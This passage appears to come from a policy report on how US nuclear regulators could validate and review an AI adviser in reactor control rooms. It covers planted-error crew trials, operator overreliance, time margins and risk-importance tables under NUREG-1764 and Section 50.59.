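- The scenarios include its failures.
- Crews rely on it later about as much as they did in the test.
- Crews can notice bad advice.

Within weeks, software that keeps learning after installation would no longer match the version that crews tested. The obvious remedy is to freeze the tested version and treat any update as a change to the control room. A frozen program can still become less accurate as pumps wear, owners replace sensors, and readings drift away from the data on which it was trained. If the program is a language model that looks up plant procedures, its answers can also change whenever somebody revises a document. The owner therefore needs to freeze or track the documents too, and to keep comparing the program's output with what actually happened. Each update would also raise the question, as staged testing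 does, of whether earlier results still count.

Testing an AI's failures is harder. For a conventional system, engineers can list the ways in which it fails and put the important ones into scenarios. Nobody can write a complete list for an AI, and a small test is unlikely to reveal the failures by chance. If an adviser were wrong in one accident out of 50, the chance of seeing even one wrong answer in 12 trials would be

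1 − 0.98¹² = 22 percent.

Testers can get around this by planting wrong advice. For example, they can display a diagnosis of a leaking steam generator when a pipe has broken, in the adviser's usual style, and watch what the crew does. They can do this without knowing why the adviser might make that mistake. NUREG-0711 already calls for failures of instruments and interfaces in the scenarios, so planted advice fits the existing method. However, testers will plant only mistakes they can imagine. Collecting real errors from long simulator runs of the adviser without a crew would give them better material and cost much less than crew time.

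Validation is weakest at testing reliance, because reliance changes with experience. Crews in a validation have used the adviser for only a few weeks and expect trouble. After two years of good advice, they may see checking it as a waste of time. Stein calls this learned carelessness, and points out that oversight measured when a system enters service may not predict oversight two years later. He is writing about regulators who use AI to review documents, but the effect should be at least as strong for a crew in a hurry. Crews can also lose skills. Spirito (2024) notes that investigators have attributed several aerospace accidents to skills lost through reliance on automation.

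Monitoring can address this if the owner measures the crews as well as the software. Stein suggests tracking how often people accept or reject the AI's output and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch. Suppose a plant has six crews, and instructors insert four pieces of wrong advice a year into each crew's simulator training, 24 in all. Crews that catch 90 percent would find about 22. If the catch rate fell to 60 percent, they would find about 14, and the owner would see the decline within a year, whereas decades might pass before an accident in the real control room revealed it.

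Operators expect trouble in training, so even this measure overstates their performance. Bye suggests mixing good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay active, though he calls this a wild idea. Airport security does something similar by showing screeners false X-ray images. On a working reactor, the software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone could act on it, and the exercise could teach operators to distrust the software's advice when they need it. Trying the idea on a simulator first would be sensible.

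Whether a crew can notice bad advice depends on having independent information and enough time to use it. An operator who checks the adviser against the main screen learns nothing if both read the same stuck sensor. Checking also uses up minutes. In the earlier worked example, the sump switchover takes nine minutes and the crew has 20. Say that the adviser saves two minutes by finding the procedure, and that confirming its diagnosis on separate instruments takes three:

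9 − 2 + 3 = 10 minutes.

The NRC's time test then adds the time needed to recover from the worst credible error. When operators use an AI adviser, following a wrong diagnosis from it is a credible error. Suppose recovery takes 12 minutes. The total is then 22 minutes, and the action fails the test even though the adviser made most of the work faster.

Owners can also let the safety case depend entirely on conventional systems. The adviser would get no credit in the accident analysis, the ordinary alarms and automatic protection would keep working without it, and a crew could turn it off and carry on. The three regulators recommend this approach, which removes the need to prove that the AI is reliable. But a wrong diagnosis from the adviser could still lead a crew to override working protection, as the Three Mile Island crew did. The safety case therefore also needs either a check that no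 advice can lead operators to defeat the conventional systems or an interlock that blocks the command.

The existing crew tests could provide good evidence about an AI adviser that gets no safety credit if its software is frozen, the trials include planted errors, and monitoring continues. A few trials in which the adviser happens to be right would provide almost no evidence. The tests cannot support the use of an AI that acts on its own in seconds, because no crew has time to catch its mistakes.

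### An AI adviser under NUREG-1764

Suppose the owner of an operating plant adds an AI adviser that names the most likely accident and the next procedure, but leaves the controls and the operators' steps unchanged. Reviewers would have to use NUREG-1764, although the NRC did not write it for this kind of change.

Take the plant from the earlier section on ranking, with a core damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years and an important action that fails one time in 100. Assume that with correct advice the crew fails only one time in 1,000, and that with wrong advice it fails half the time. If the advice is wrong in 2 percent of accidents, the new error probability is

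0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.011,

which is slightly worse than having no adviser. The next table gives the results for other rates of wrong advice.

| Wrong advice | Error probability | Core damage frequency, per million | Region | Risk Achievement Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.010 | 20.0 | | 4.0 |
| Never | 0.001 | 19.5 | III | 4.1 |
| 2 percent | 0.011 | 20.1 | III | 4.0 |
| 6 percent | 0.031 | 21.3 | II | 3.7 |

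The bottom row uses Bye's example of an AI that is right 94 percent of the time. Even so, it makes the crew three times as likely to fail. The outcome depends almost entirely on how often the AI gives wrong advice and how often crews follow it. Regulators agree that nobody can yet calculate how often the advice will be wrong, and how often crews follow wrong advice can only be roughly estimated by planting errors.

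Risk Achievement Worth hardly changes, because it is calculated as if the action always fails. It is about 4 whether the plant has a good adviser, a bad one or none, so reviewers cannot tell from it that the operators' work has changed.

It can also hide a new dependence between actions. An adviser that wrongly reports the backup pumps as running would cause operators to miss both the control-room start and the local start from the earlier example. Reviewers should therefore group all the actions that depend on the same diagnosis. Grouping the two pump starts moves the review from near the bottom of Level II to the boundary with Level I.

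Operators have a new task, noticing when the adviser is wrong, which an analyst could add to the risk model as a separate action. If the advice were wrong in 2 percent of accidents, always failing to notice would raise the core damage frequency only from 20.1 to 20.7 per million. The task's Risk Achievement Worth would be 1.03, close to the value of 1 for an action that makes no difference. That low figure depends on the assumed 2 percent, and the task would matter much more if the real rate were ten times higher. A cautious reviewer would give checking the adviser the same level of review as the action that the advice concerns.

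Reviewers then turn to the 12 qualitative questions, which should help them identify the change from doing the work to checking it. Some answers are clearly yes, because the displays change and the training should too. Others could mislead, because the adviser moves work from people to automation and seems to make the action simpler and better supported, which is a reason to lower the level of review. Reviewers can avoid this by treating "detect and reject wrong advice" as a new action and answering the questions for that action. It is more complex than following a procedure, it arises under time pressure, and operators have no experience of it. The level of review should therefore stay the same or go up.

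A Level II review requires only a walkthrough by one crew. If the AI adviser is right throughout, the walkthrough shows only that operators can follow good advice. At least one trial should include a wrong diagnosis, and more than one crew should face it. The deterministic checks also give reviewers grounds to question an owner who relies on training operators to be skeptical, which the NRC would call a programmatic activity. Reviewers could ask for a design fix, such as a display that shows the adviser's conclusion beside the independent readings that support or contradict it.

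The NRC does this review only if the owner asks for approval. An owner could describe the adviser as an optional source of information, estimate that it lowers risk slightly, and conclude under Section 50.59 that it does not need NRC approval. The July 2026 proposal to accept risk results would make that conclusion easier to defend, since the second row of the table shows a decrease. Software vendors already offer help with Section 50.59 paperwork. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a September 2025 talk by Nuclearn on how AI is transforming these reviews. If owners had to list the checking of AI advice as a human action in every Section 50.59 evaluation, they would at least have to consider that task before the adviser reached the control room.
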